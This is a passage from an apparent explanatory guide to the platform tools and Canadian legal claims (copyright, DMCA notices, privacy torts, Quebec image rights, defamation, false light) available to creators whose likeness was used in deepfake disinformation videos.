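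In an earlier test with some American creators, registration involved an ID check and a live selfie scan through a company called Jumio, according to The Verge's *TikTok is testing an AI likeness detection tool*. TikTok spokesperson Zachary Kizer told Net Influencer that TikTok doesn't keep the ID documents and uses the facial information only to look for matches and possible unauthorised uses. For the global version, Kitson says only that a certified outside service checks identity.

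Once a creator in the American test had registered, the system scanned new uploads and showed the creator possible matches. The creator could then report a post or a whole account from inside the tool, but an alert did not remove anything by itself. In the global version, too, TikTok's staff investigate the reports.

Scanning only new uploads would miss videos posted before the creator registered. If the global tool works the same way, someone copied in October who signed up in late November would still have to find those fakes by hand. The tool also searches only TikTok, and nothing in these descriptions suggests it recognises a cloned voice played over other pictures.

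How well the system would find the network's videos depends on how TikTok built it. Matching the face should be easy, since most of the face is real. If the system shows only the matches that TikTok's software also judges to be AI-generated, it could miss nearly as many videos as the AI label did. If it shows every match, the creator will have to sort the fakes from reaction videos, news clips and fan accounts.

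Mistaken matches could add to that pile. Suppose, using two invented numbers, that people upload 20 million videos a day and the system wrongly matches a creator's face in one of every million. The creator would get 20 false alerts a day, perhaps alongside one or two actual deepfakes. Checking those alerts is still far better than searching through every upload, but the false ones are a good reason for a person to review each match before TikTok removes anything.

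Jasmin Laine might qualify under CP24's description, but not if TikTok limits the tool to politicians and officials. The views she reports are spread across several platforms, so they don't show how large her TikTok following is. Too little is confirmed about Ron Butler's TikTok presence to judge whether he qualifies. Both could find out by checking their account settings for the tool.

### YouTube's and Meta's tools

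YouTube's version is older and open to more creators. YouTube began developing it in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, which represents performers, and tested it with top creators such as MrBeast, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* reports that YouTube later extended it to all eligible creators aged 18 or older.

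The person signing up must own or manage a channel, and YouTube says the tool isn't available in some countries. Participants in the March 2026 pilot for politicians and journalists had to submit a government ID and a video selfie. Some creators would rather not share these. TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry first likeness detection tool* quotes a Reddit user who had access but decided that YouTube already had enough of their face. The choice is awkward for someone who has just been deepfaked, although these creators already publish hours of video showing their faces.

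When YouTube finds a match, the creator reviews it and can ask for removal through the privacy complaint process. Laine or Butler could use the tool if they meet those conditions and it is available in Canada. It wouldn't find the videos on TikTok and Instagram, but it could detect the same fakes if anyone reposted them on YouTube.

Meta's known tools are a poorer fit. In 2024 it began testing facial recognition to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces, by comparing suspect advertisements with the celebrities' profile pictures. That check wouldn't apply here because the network posted ordinary videos. In 2025 Meta introduced a tool that looks for copies of reels (short videos) that a creator has posted on Facebook. It matches videos rather than faces, so it might recognise stolen footage, but it is unknown whether it would do so after the mouth had been replaced and the footage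 looped backward. It is unconfirmed whether Meta offers creators a face search for ordinary Instagram posts.

### The case against automatic removal

The platforms' best argument for not removing every match is that some are parody. A comedian might redub a politician or a well-known commentator in a way no viewer would mistake for the real person. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that the company preserves parody and satire, even of world leaders, and that detecting a face doesn't guarantee removal.

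Automatic removal would also be easy to abuse. A commentator who regretted something they had really said could claim the clip was a deepfake and have it taken down. Identity checks wouldn't prevent that, because the complaint would come from the person in the video. The platform has to look at the video itself, so a complaint that shows the original clip beside the fake is stronger than a denial alone.

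The other argument is about volume. Tech experts told Serapio that social media companies lack the capacity to police all the content their own apps help to generate. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, or over 150,000 a day, and stopped nearly 65 million spam accounts from being created. The network's 257 TikTok accounts would be less than 0.2% of one day's removals.

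TikTok's figures for how quickly it removes videos don't measure how many bad videos it misses, because they are percentages of the videos it removed. In South Africa, it removed 1.13 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, 99.9% of them before any user reported them and 98.4% within a day of posting, according to ITWeb. A platform that found only 10 of 100 bad videos and removed all 10 before anyone complained would have a rate of 100%. The South African figures also imply that only about 1,100 of the removals came after a user's report, which is discouraging for anyone planning to file reports.

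It makes sense for TikTok to search with software first because there are so many videos, and to have people check the results because some may be parody. Neither difficulty explains why the network's accounts stayed up for three months. Eight outside researchers found 257 of them on TikTok without the company's access to login records, device details and upload histories.

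## Using copyright in the original video

Copyright covers the videos creators film of themselves, but not their faces, because a face is not a work that someone created. The network made its fakes from such videos, so a creator can file a copyright complaint without having to show that the account is impersonating anyone or that its false claims could cause significant harm. An ordinary report can fail on either question. The creator does have to show that they own the footage and that someone copied a large enough part of it without permission.

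Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985) treats a video as a cinematographic work, with or without a soundtrack, so copyright still protects the picture if an operator removes the sound. Section 3(1), as quoted in Coast Mountain College's *Copyright*, gives the owner the sole right to reproduce the work "or any substantial part thereof". Copyright in Canada is automatic, so the creator doesn't need to have registered the video. As of June 2026, Parliament had last amended the Act in November 2024.

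### Who owns the footage

Under section 13 of the *Copyright Act*, the author of a work is normally its first owner. A creator who films themselves with a phone and edits the video is almost certainly its author. If an opponent disputes that in court, section 34.1 requires the judge to presume that the person whose name appears on the work in the usual way is its author, and that the author owns it, unless someone proves otherwise.

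If the creator made the video as part of a job, the employer is the first owner of the copyright unless the two have agreed otherwise. This rule doesn't cover freelancers. A podcast network that distributes an independent creator's show owns the copyright only if the creator signed it over in writing. Projects that employees make on their own time belong to them, but Copibec's *Copyright in a business context* warns that ownership can be less clear when the subject is close to their work. A reporter who posts political commentary in the evenings should check the employment contract before filing a complaint.

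Jasmin Laine used to be a broadcaster. Her former employer probably owns the clips from those years, and she probably owns what she has filmed for herself since. The owner of the *Angry Mortgage* recordings is unconfirmed.

As of 2025, TikTok's terms let uploaders keep the copyright in their videos but gave the company a broad licence, which included letting other users adapt them. An operator could claim to have relied on that permission, but the argument would be weak if the fake broke TikTok's rule on labelling AI content.

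### Whether 21 seconds is a substantial part

The leading Canadian case on partial copying concerned a children's television show. Claude Robinson spent years developing *The Adventures of Robinson Curiosity* and gave a copy to two directors of the production company Cinar. In September 1995 he saw *Robinson Sucroë* on television, whose hero also had a beard, glasses and a straw hat and lived on an island. In *Cinar Corp. v. Robinson* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the finding that Cinar and others had infringed his copyright.

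The Supreme Court of Canada defined a substantial part of a work as one that represents a substantial portion of the author's skill and judgment. JIPLP's *Supreme Court of Canada rules on substantial copying* (2014) quotes the court's rule that judges decide this by the part's "quality rather than its quantity". The judge has to consider everything the defendant copied as a whole instead of dismissing it piece by piece. Changing the copied material, or putting it into a very different work, isn't necessarily a defence.

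Raven took 21 seconds of Ashley Hetherington's four-minute video, or just under 9%. No fixed percentage decides whether that is enough to infringe copyright. Those 21 seconds supplied all the visuals in Raven's video, but that doesn't help Hetherington's claim, because under *Cinar* the judge measures the copied part against the plaintiff's work, not the defendant's.

Her better argument is that, in those 21 seconds, the operator took her framing, lighting, setting and gestures. The clip was also the video's opening, which creators often plan with particular care because that is where viewers decide whether to keep watching. Cinar lost even though Robinson had never managed to produce his show, so there was no footage to copy.

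The operator could reply that Hetherington's skill went mainly into what she said, none of which is in the fake. A fixed shot of someone talking also involves fewer visual choices than an edited video with cutaways and graphics. And WestlawNext Canada's *Phrase of the Week* quotes the Court as saying that the Act doesn't protect every "particle" of a work.

A Canadian court would probably find that 21 continuous seconds of video is a substantial part of the original, because it is much more than a particle. Three seconds of the same shot, looped more often, would be a harder case.

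### Fair dealing

Canadian law allows some copying without permission. Section 29 of the *Copyright Act* permits fair dealing for research, private study, education, parody or satire. Other sections add news reporting, criticism and review, provided the user names the source and, if the source gives it, the author. The copying must be for one of these purposes and must also be fair. In a 2004 case about a law library's photocopies, the Supreme Court told judges to assess fairness by looking at the purpose and character of the use, the amount taken, the alternatives, the nature of the original and the effect on it.

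Raven's video is a poor fit for parody or satire. It presented a script about tariffs as Hetherington's sincere opinion. It didn't mock her or her views on dating, and nothing in it indicated that it was a joke. A news reporting defence would fail if Raven didn't credit her, and there is no sign that it did.

Even if the operator had an accepted purpose, they would struggle to show that the use was fair, because anyone who wants to talk about Canadian job losses can film a willing presenter. The operator's best argument is that a video about tariffs doesn't compete with one about dating, but that alone is unlikely to be enough.

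### The exception for user-generated content

A harder defence for creators to overcome is section 29.21 of the *Copyright Act*, which lets individuals use published works to make new ones for non-commercial purposes. It protects only individuals, and the network's operators might be a company or a government. The new work must also have copyright of its own. The operators often used AI to write their scripts, and Canadian law hasn't settled how much a person must contribute before AI-assisted material has copyright.

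The exception then has four conditions, and the operator must meet all of them:

- **The use must be solely non-commercial.** The network had no visible way to make money, so the operator might pass. Evidence that someone meant to sell the accounts later would change that.
- **The new work must mention the source and the author named there, if that is reasonable.** The operator could easily have put Hetherington's handle in the caption. Hiding the source from viewers isn't a good reason for leaving it out.
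- **The operator must have had reasonable grounds to believe the original wasn't itself infringing.** This is easy to meet, since Hetherington had posted her own video on her own account.
- **The new work must not substantially harm the original's market or its possible uses.** The harm can be "financial or otherwise", but it has to affect the use of the video, and nobody will watch a tariff script as a substitute for dating advice. A creator would need evidence that the fake made the original less valuable, for example because a sponsor withdrew from it.

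The creator's most reliable answer is therefore that the operator didn't credit the source. An operator who did might have a real argument under this section, at least against a claim for copyright infringement.

### Canada's notice and notice

A Canadian creator can send a complaint through the platform under either Canadian or American law. Under Canada's notice and notice system, which took effect in January 2015, the platform or internet provider must pass the complaint on to the user. But Mondaq's *Canada's Notice and Notice Copyright Regime in Force* confirms that neither has to remove anything.

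Section 41.25 of the *Copyright Act* sets out the contents. The notice must be in writing and give:

- the creator's name and address;
- the original video and the creator's right in it;
- the online location of the copy;
- the infringement claimed, with its date and time.

It must not offer a settlement, demand money or personal information, or link to such an offer or demand.

Under section 41.26 of the *Copyright Act*, the recipient must forward a valid notice as soon as feasible and tell the creator that it has done so, or why it couldn't. It must also keep records that could identify the user for six months, or for a year if the creator sues and notifies the recipient within those six months. For a notice that arrives on 10 December 2026, the six months would end on 10 June 2027. A recipient that fails to meet these duties owes the creator $5,000 to $10,000.

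The video stays up, so there is no counter-notice procedure. These two sections set no penalty for a false claim, though a sender who lies could still be liable under other laws. The internet provider TekSavvy tells customers in *Third Party Copyright Notices* that a sender can't make them do anything without going to court. Someone running a disinformation network from abroad would presumably ignore the notice.

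The main reason to send an infringement notice is to preserve records that may later help identify the operator. But the notice contains the creator's address, and the platform forwards it to the person who stole the footage. A creator worried about harassment should ask a lawyer whether a business address is acceptable.

### The American takedown notice

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, offers a way to get the video removed. It protects platforms from financial liability for their users' infringements if they remove material when the copyright owner complains. Platforms can refuse, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains, but they then risk losing that protection. Meta is an American company and TikTok operates in the United States, so both have reason to accept a valid notice from a Canadian.

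The sender doesn't need a lawyer or a copyright registration. They can use the platform's copyright form or write to its agent listed in the Copyright Office's directory. The notice must identify the original and the copy, give enough information to find the copy, and include the sender's contact details and signature. The sender must state that they believe in good faith that neither the owner nor the law allows the use. They must also confirm that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner.

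In a copyright complaint, a creator should describe what was copied, for example "The picture in this video copies the first 21 seconds of mine." Saying only "this is a deepfake of me" doesn't make a copyright claim, so the creator should leave the unauthorized use of their face for other complaints.

The platform must then remove the video "expeditiously" and notify the person who posted it. The law doesn't set a specific deadline, although the Copyright Office expects larger platforms to act faster than smaller ones.

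The user can reply with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The counter-notice must give the user's name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of an American court. The platform then has to restore the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the creator tells the platform that they have sued. An operator who wants to stay hidden has good reason not to reply, but could invent the details. The threat of perjury does little to deter someone American authorities can't reach.

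Suing in the United States to keep one video down would rarely be worth the cost. The owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing. A Canadian creator should ask a lawyer whether a video published worldwide on TikTok could count as an American work. The Copyright Claims Board, a cheaper American forum for disputes up to US$30,000, doesn't hear claims against people who live outside the United States.

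Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe the other side's damages and legal fees. An American appeals court also held in *Lenz v. Universal* (2015) that owners must consider fair use, the broader American counterpart of fair dealing, before they send a notice. Raven's operator could cite the new political script and the short extract to argue fair use, but the video made no comment on the footage it used. A critic who plays ten seconds of a commentator's video to argue with it has a much stronger case, so creators shouldn't use these notices against their critics.

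The DMCA notice is the better choice for a creator whom the network has copied, though they can also send a Canadian notice to preserve the records. The DMCA notice has another advantage over an ordinary report, because platforms must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. If Andrei Jikh owns the clip behind the six fakes of him, he could list them all in one notice and ask Instagram to apply its policy to the account that posted them.

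### What a Canadian court could award

A creator who sues in Canada can ask for an injunction, compensation for losses and a share of the infringer's profits. Losses are hard to prove, and the network may have made no profits. The creator can instead choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss.

Section 38.1 of the *Copyright Act* sets statutory damages at $500 to $20,000 for each work if the infringement was commercial, and $100 to $5,000 in total for all the works in the case if it was not. These limits don't rise with the number of fakes. A creator could get at most $20,000 for six commercial fakes made from one video, but up to $60,000 for fakes made from three videos. If the fakes were non-commercial, the maximum would be $5,000 in either case.

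The rule is even harsher when one operator has copied many people. Once one copyright owner chooses statutory damages for a defendant's non-commercial infringements, no other owner can choose them for infringements the defendant committed before that lawsuit began. If a single operator ran the whole network without a commercial purpose, only the first creator to choose statutory damages could collect them, and the others would have to prove their actual losses. A court could still add punitive damages.

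Robinson's trial lasted 83 days and included more than 40 witnesses, and the Supreme Court ruled 18 years after he saw the rival show. The trial judge awarded him about $5.2 million, though the amount later changed on appeal. A dispute over one short clip should be far simpler, and the Act provides a quicker procedure, but legal fees could easily exceed a $5,000 award.

### Moral rights

Section 14.1 of the *Copyright Act* also gives authors moral rights, including the right to the integrity of the work. An author can waive these rights but can't transfer them, and selling the copyright doesn't by itself waive them. A creator who made a video for an employer may still have this claim even if the employer owns the copyright.

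Section 28.2 of the *Copyright Act* fits the network's fakes well. Someone infringes an author's right to the integrity of a work by modifying it, or by using it in association with a product, service, cause or institution, if that harms the author's honour or reputation. Replacing Hetherington's mouth and voice modified her video. It is less clear whether scripts that argue both sides of a question promote a "cause", but she would need to prove only the modification or the association, not both.

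She would also have to prove the harm, which the law presumes only for changes to paintings, sculptures and engravings. LawNow's *Moral Rights in Canadian Copyright Law* describes harm as a question of fact that depends on witnesses. Followers who believed the fake would be useful witnesses, as would a sponsor who withdrew because of it. The fair dealing and user-generated content exceptions refer only to infringement of copyright, so an operator who satisfied one of them could still be found to have infringed her moral rights.

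Creators can raise moral rights in a Canadian lawsuit but not in a DMCA notice, which deals only with copyright. Moral rights protect authors, so they don't help a guest filmed by a television crew. Section 17.1 of the *Copyright Act* gives performers similar rights, but only in live sound performances and sound recordings, and a lip-sync fake discards the original sound.

### Where copyright stops helping

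An operator can avoid most copyright claims by generating the whole scene. If AI produces a new room, clothes and movements around a creator's face, the result may contain no recognisable part of any original video. The creator might still have a claim if the software worked from a particular photograph and reproduced much of it. Emily Schuman took the car selfie that appeared in the weight-loss advertisement, so she probably owned its copyright and could have sent a notice.

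Creators who appear in someone else's footage need the owner's help to make a copyright complaint. A commentator deepfaked from a television interview can ask the broadcaster to complain or to authorise them to do so. The broadcaster has its own reason to agree, since the deepfake may also show its studio or logo, but it doesn't have to.

Re-uploads are the most common problem for everyone else. A takedown notice covers the copies it identifies, and American law doesn't require the platform to search for others. The platform's policy on repeat infringers doesn't help much if the operator opens a new account and the platform doesn't connect it to the old one.

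## Suing over a stolen face, voice or reputation

Copyright covers the video a creator filmed, but a creator who wants to sue over the use of their face or voice, or over damage to their reputation, needs a different claim. Which claim to use depends largely on the province. There is no known Canadian civil ruling from 2025 or 2026 on a non-sexual deepfake of a real person, so a creator who sues will be asking a judge to apply cases that didn't involve deepfakes, such as those about a football photograph, a doctor-rating website and a family dispute.

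An invented example makes the claims easier to compare. Claire is a Canadian political commentator who earns her living from sponsors. A stranger takes one of her videos, redraws her mouth, adds a copy of her voice and posts the result on TikTok under another name. In it, she appears to announce that Donald Trump has given Canada 48 hours to accept his trade terms. Trump has set no such deadline. The video doesn't advertise anything or name Claire, but some of her followers recognise her, and a sponsor writes to ask why she is making up news.

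Claire is fictional, but the network did spread a made-up 48-hour ultimatum, and Steel and the co-authors found that it was the most-played story. Suppose Claire has identified the operator and can bring them to court, which may be the hardest part in practice. She could live in any province.

### Appropriation of personality

Claire would probably look first at appropriation of personality, the tort (civil wrong) of using someone's likeness without permission, usually for commercial gain. The law firm Lerners' *Privacy Through the Ages* traces it in Ontario to *Krouse v. Chrysler Canada* (1973). Krouse played football for the Hamilton Tiger-Cats. Chrysler used a game photograph that prominently showed his back and jersey number on the Spotter, a promotional gadget for football fans. The Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that the tort could exist but ruled against him because Chrysler had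 used the sport, rather than Krouse himself, to attract customers.

George Athans, a world champion water-skier, won his case four years later. He used a photograph of himself in a slalom turn as his trademark, and a public relations firm copied it as a line drawing for a summer camp's brochure and magazine advertisement. In *Athans v. Canadian Adventure Camps Ltd* (1977), the Ontario High Court of Justice found that only a few water-skiing experts would recognise him and that customers were very unlikely to think he had endorsed the camp. It still held the camp and the firm liable because they had used his image for commercial advantage without his consent.

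Under *Athans*, Claire wouldn't have to prove that anyone believed the video. It also wouldn't matter much that the account left out her name, as long as people who follow Canadian politics know her face. A bodybuilder in British Columbia lost a similar case in 1986 because the photograph showed only his torso.

She would have difficulty proving the commercial advantage. In 1995 a journalist published a book of photographs and conversations from his time with the pianist Glenn Gould in 1956, and Gould's estate sued. The Ontario Court of Justice, in *Gould Estate v Stoddart Publishing* (1996), dismissed the claim by distinguishing "sales" from "subject". Using a celebrity to sell something else, as in an endorsement or a poster, can be appropriation of personality, but a biography or satirical sketch can't be, because the celebrity is its subject. The Court of Appeal for Ontario later upheld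 the result on other grounds.

Claire's fake fits neither category. It isn't about her, and although the operator used her credibility to make a story more convincing, much as an advertiser uses a celebrity's, nothing was for sale. The Gould judge also quoted an American decision protecting portrayals that contribute to political debate, provided the information is "not false or defamatory". An invented ultimatum wouldn't qualify for that protection, but the operator needs a defence only if Claire first establishes the tort.

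She could argue that the operator gained in some other way. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia, in *RateMDs Inc. v. Bleuler* (2025), quoted a textbook definition that includes using a likeness "for the user's own gain" as well as in advertising. According to an article on Mondaq, an Alberta judge in *Hay v. Platinum Equities* (2012) protected an accountant after a company forged his signature to get a loan. The accountant wasn't famous, and the company hadn't put him in an advertisement.

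If Claire found that a client had paid the operator, or that the operator had sold the account once it had followers, she would have a reasonable argument for gain. Otherwise she would probably lose, because the network had no visible way to make money. Emily Schuman's fake weight-loss advertisement would be a far easier case because somebody used her face to sell a product.

Even a win might not bring much money. The judge awarded Athans $500, or ten cents for each of roughly 2,500 copies of the brochure and 2,500 of the advertisement, and admitted that the amounts were arbitrary. He was trying to estimate what Athans could have charged for permission, although Athans would never have lent his name to a camp without taking part in it. Claire would never have sold her face for a false news story either, but her normal fee for a sponsored video might be a starting point. At ten cents a play,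 a fake with the network's average of 6,900 plays would bring her $690.

An order to stop may be worth more to her. In *Salé v. Barr* (2003), an Alberta judge temporarily stopped a photographer from selling posters of a famous Olympic figure-skating pair. The judge's reason, quoted in Mondaq's *A problem on the rise*, was the harm of losing control over what one's image "is associated with". Athans didn't get an injunction because nobody expected the camp to use the drawing again. Claire has a better case for one against an operator who posts new fakes every week.

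She might also sue for passing off, the claim a business brings when a competitor misleads customers about whose product they are getting. Her product is videos of herself talking about politics, and the fake looks like one. But she would have to show that viewers took it for her work and that this hurt her business. Athans lost on this claim because the camp's customers wouldn't have recognised him.

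### Privacy statutes in four provinces

British Columbia, Manitoba, Saskatchewan, and Newfoundland and Labrador each have a statute that makes violation of privacy a tort. All four statutes deal with the use of someone's likeness, but they differ on the purpose the user must have had.

The narrowest of the provincial laws is British Columbia's *Privacy Act* (1996). Section 3 covers the use of a person's name or "portrait", which includes a moving likeness, to advertise or promote the sale of, or other trading in, property or services. Claire's face in a video is a portrait, but the operator wasn't promoting a sale. The section doesn't mention voices, although Mondaq's *Legal considerations in Canada related to voice cloning* notes that most of the provincial laws do.

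The *RateMDs* decision makes it hard to read section 3 broadly. Ramona Bleuler, a physician, wanted to bring a class action against a website that published profiles and reviews of health professionals without their consent. The site made money, but the Court of Appeal threw out the claim in September 2025 because the doctors were the subject of the profiles and the site wasn't using their names to promote sales. Claire could argue that her case is different because she isn't the subject of the fake, but she would still have to show that it used her identity to promote sales.

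Section 1 of the same Act is more general and lets people sue for a wilful violation of privacy without proving damage, but only if they had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Claire filmed the clip for the public. Bleuler argued that people have a right to control how others use their information, and the court replied that the information must be private.

Claire's best answer would be *Insurance Corporation of British Columbia v. Ari* (2023). An employee of the province's public car insurer had looked up 78 customers from their licence plates and sold information to criminals. The insurer argued that names and addresses were publicly available. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that one use of information can invade privacy even if another use doesn't.

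Someone who posts a video expects strangers to watch it and perhaps mock it, but not to replace the words. But the drivers in *Ari* had to give the insurer their details, whereas a creator chooses to post, and in *RateMDs* the court refused to read *Ari* as a general right to control information. Claire's privacy claim is therefore weak in British Columbia, though a judge might let it go to trial.

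The operator could also rely on the Act's exception for publishing a matter of public interest. Trade talks are a matter of public interest, but a judge would have little reason to protect a report of something that never happened. BC Injury Law reports that the Court of Appeal upheld awards of $15,000 to each person affected by the insurance breach, apart from any losses they could prove. Claire might receive less if she won, because thirteen of those customers had been the targets of arson or shootings. She would have to sue in the province's Supreme Court because the Act doesn't allow these cases in small claims court.

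Manitoba's *The Privacy Act* (1987) covers the use of a person's name, likeness or voice for advertising or "any other purposes of gain to the user", if the person is identifiable and the user meant to exploit them. Saskatchewan's *The Privacy Act* (1978) also covers all three, and *Privacy and the Media* (2015) summarises its wording on gain similarly. Claire is identifiable, and the operator deliberately used her face and voice. The only element she would be missing is gain, which was also missing under appropriation of personality.

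Mondaq's *Legal considerations in Canada related to deepfake videos and images* argues that deepfakes are likely to lead to these statutory claims because the laws protect people's likenesses. That is right for a fake endorsement but too optimistic for a fake that makes no money. Claire could instead sue under the general ban on violating privacy in either province, because the uses of a likeness are only examples of what the ban covers. She would then face the same objection as in British Columbia, that she had made the clip public herself.

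If she won in Manitoba, the judge could award damages and order the operator to stop and to hand over their profits and the material. In setting damages, the judge would consider her distress, the effect on her business and whether the operator had apologised. Judges there haven't been particularly generous so far, according to *How much is your privacy worth* by the Manitoba law firm Fillmore Riley.

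Claire would be better off in St. John's. Newfoundland and Labrador's Act covers use for advertising, trade or "other purposes of advantage to the user". "Advantage" is broader than "gain". An operator who wants to influence Canadians or build an audience gets an advantage from a trusted face even if no money changes hands. No known decision has applied this wording to political influence, so the operator could argue that it means only financial advantage. The unauthorised use also counts as proof of a violation unless there is evidence to the contrary.

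### Image rights in Quebec

Quebec's law suits Claire best. The province has a civil code instead of the judge-made private law of the other provinces. Article 35 of the Civil Code gives everyone a right to respect for their reputation and privacy. Article 36 lists acts that may invade privacy, including using a person's name, image, likeness or voice "for a purpose other than the legitimate information of the public". Claire doesn't have to show that the operator sold or gained anything.

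In the leading case, *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa* (1998), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a $2,000 award to Pascale Claude Aubry. The arts magazine *Vice-Versa* had published a photograph of her in 1988 without her permission, showing her at 17, sitting on the steps of a building in Montreal. She won even though the photograph wasn't an advertisement and didn't attribute a statement to her, and the magazine sold only 722 copies. Because the events predated the present Civil Code, the judges relied on section 5 of Quebec's *Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms*, which protects private life.

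The majority also said that the public's right to information can outweigh a person's control over their image, particularly if the person is a public figure. The operator would point out that Claire comments on politics for a living. That is a poor defence for faking her announcement of an event that never happened, because the public gets no legitimate information from it. It would work well for a newspaper that printed a real photograph of her beside a story about her work.

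Claire would still have to prove fault, an injury and a link between them. Making the fake is an obvious fault. Aubry had testified that people laughed at her, which suggests that the threshold for injury isn't high. The messages from Claire's followers and sponsor could also help show injury. She could recover lost income if she could prove it, and the Quebec Charter allows punitive damages for an unlawful and intentional violation.

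Her lawyer should base the claim on Quebec law from the start. Bleuler's proposed class action covered several provinces, but the first judge left out Quebec residents because the pleadings hadn't properly addressed Quebec law. A person in Quebec also has only a year after learning of a defamatory statement to sue over it.

### Defamation

People can sue for defamation in every province without proving commercial gain or an expectation of privacy. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada set out what a plaintiff has to prove. The words must be defamatory, meaning they would tend to lower the plaintiff's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. They must refer to the plaintiff, and the defendant must have communicated them to at least one other person. The court then presumes that the words are false and did some harm, and the defendant has to prove a defence.

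Publication is easy to prove because one viewer is enough. The video refers to Claire if people recognise her face, and the followers who wrote to her can testify that they did. The main dispute will be whether the video lowers her reputation.

That depends on what the viewer knows. Viewers who believe both the video and the ultimatum have no reason to think less of Claire, who seems to be passing on important news, and those who realise the video is fake won't blame her either. The video hurts her reputation among viewers who believe she said it but know that Trump set no deadline. It makes her look careless or dishonest to them, which is an attack on her competence as a commentator.

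Judges generally look at what people knew when they saw the material, so a viewer who learned a week later that the story was false may not count. But Canadian courts have generally treated each viewing of something online as a new publication. Once 48 hours have passed and nothing has happened, anyone who finds the video can tell that the story was false, so Claire's case improves if the operator leaves it up. The operator could argue that no reasonable viewer would take such a crude fake seriously, but the sponsor's message is good evidence against that.

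Claire would have more trouble if the fake had given her a political opinion instead of false news. The test uses an ordinary reasonable person, who may be much less upset than her angriest subscribers. Many respectable Canadians want lower tariffs and many want higher ones, so a judge would be reluctant to rule that either view is shameful, even if Claire lost half her audience because of the fake. A script full of racist abuse, however, would lower almost anyone's reputation without further explanation.

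Falsely attributing an ordinary opinion to someone can also be defamatory because of what people know about that person. In *Tolley v. Fry* (1931), which the Ontario High Court of Justice cited in *Athans*, a chocolate company drew the amateur golfer Cyril Tolley in an advertisement with one of its bars sticking out of his pocket. The House of Lords held that the advertisement, though harmless in itself, could be defamatory because people who knew golf could conclude that he had taken money and compromised his amateur status.

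Suppose Claire had spent the autumn calling for tariffs on American goods and the fake showed her ridiculing the idea. The fake would be defamatory if it led followers to think someone had paid her to change her position, but not if they thought only that she had changed her mind. She would need witnesses who knew her earlier position and concluded that she had been paid. Contradictory scripts like the network's for Andrei Jikh would help such a claim, because a person who appears to argue both sides within a few days looks insincere to anyone who sees both.

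The usual defences wouldn't help the operator much. The operator could hardly prove that Claire is dishonest by pointing to a statement they invented. Fair comment requires an opinion based on true facts. Canadian law also protects responsible reporting on matters of public interest, but only for people who tried to check their story.

Ontario and British Columbia let a defendant ask the court to dismiss a lawsuit early if it targets speech on a matter of public interest. Lawyers call this an anti-SLAPP motion, after "strategic lawsuits against public participation". The subject of the fake is plainly public, so an operator who appeared in court might try one. A Facebook user who had accused an Ontario developer of corruption did so in *Solmar Inc. v. Hall* (2026), a case described by the law firm BLG (2026). The Court of Appeal for Ontario agreed that the posts concerned a matter of public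 interest but let the developer's defamation claim proceed. It also confirmed that a defendant who loses such a motion may have to pay costs if malice may have motivated the posts. Claire's operator would be in a worse position than someone with a genuine complaint about local politics.

Defamation could also pay more than the other claims. *Cyber Libel Updates* (2026) reports on *Browne v. Picart*, in which an Ontario court upheld a Small Claims Court award of $35,000 to each of two people whom a blogger had defamed. The judges noted that a blog can reach a large audience and stays online, and that the blogger had refused to take the post down. A written request to remove the video would therefore be worth sending, even if Claire expected the operator to ignore it. Small Claims Court is cheaper and can now award up to $50,000, but it can't order anyone to stop posting.

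### False light

False light is publicity that presents a person falsely in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. An Ontario judge recognised it for the first time in Canada in 2019, in *Yenovkian v. Gulian*. During a dispute over their children, a father had run an online campaign accusing the mother of kidnapping, child abuse and other crimes. She also had to show that he knew he was portraying her falsely or was reckless about whether he was. The judge said that the publicity doesn't have to be defamatory.

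This claim avoids the biggest problems in Claire's others because she doesn't need to show that the operator gained, that the original clip was private or that viewers think less of her. The operator knew she hadn't spoken the words, and the video went out to thousands of strangers, which counts as publicity.

The misrepresentation may not be offensive enough. The operator would argue that Claire discusses trade every day and that one more video about it is a nuisance at most, far less serious than a false accusation of child abuse. Claire would reply that somebody used her face and voice to deceive her own country during trade talks, and that she would never have agreed to it. Her reply is persuasive, but *Yenovkian* is so much more extreme that it gives a judge little guidance. The decision would be easier if the fake had shown her urging people to panic, or if there had been six fakes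 instead of one.

The mother in *Yenovkian* received $100,000 for invasion of privacy, $150,000 in punitive damages, and further damages for mental suffering. Claire should expect much less for a single video.

Ontario is the only province where the claim has a clear legal basis. Lerners counts four privacy torts there, more than in any other province, though *Yenovkian* is a trial decision and an appeal court could disagree with it. The law firm AHBL's *The interplay between BC's statutory tort of privacy* states that British Columbia has no judge-made privacy tort, so Claire would have to persuade the court to create one. Plaintiffs in Quebec don't need false light because the Civil Code already protects image and reputation. The law in the remaining provinces is unsettled.

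### Internet harassment

Two Ontario decisions deal with people who attack others online, but neither fits a deepfake network well. The defendant in *Caplan v. Atas* (2021) had abused many people on the internet, in a campaign going back decades (O'Brien, Sachar and Popuri, 2021, *Ontario Superior Court recognizes new cause of action addressing internet harassment*). Two years earlier, the Court of Appeal had refused to recognise a general tort of harassment in *Merrifield v. Canada*. Justice Corbett decided that the facts in *Caplan* were different and the existing remedies inadequate, and recognised a tort limited to harassment in internet communications.

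Torys' *Ontario recognizes tort of online harassment* (2021) calls the test stringent. The defendant must have acted maliciously or recklessly, and the communications must be so outrageous in character, duration and degree that they go beyond all bounds of decency. The defendant must also have intended to cause fear, anxiety or emotional upset, or to attack the plaintiff's dignity, and the plaintiff must have suffered that harm.

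Claire could show that the operator acted deliberately and that the video upset her. But one video isn't a long campaign, and its target was the Canadian public. The operator may have picked her only because her clip had good lighting. She could argue that using a person as a puppet attacks their dignity whatever the motive, but a judge who followed *Caplan* closely would probably want evidence that the operator meant to hurt her.

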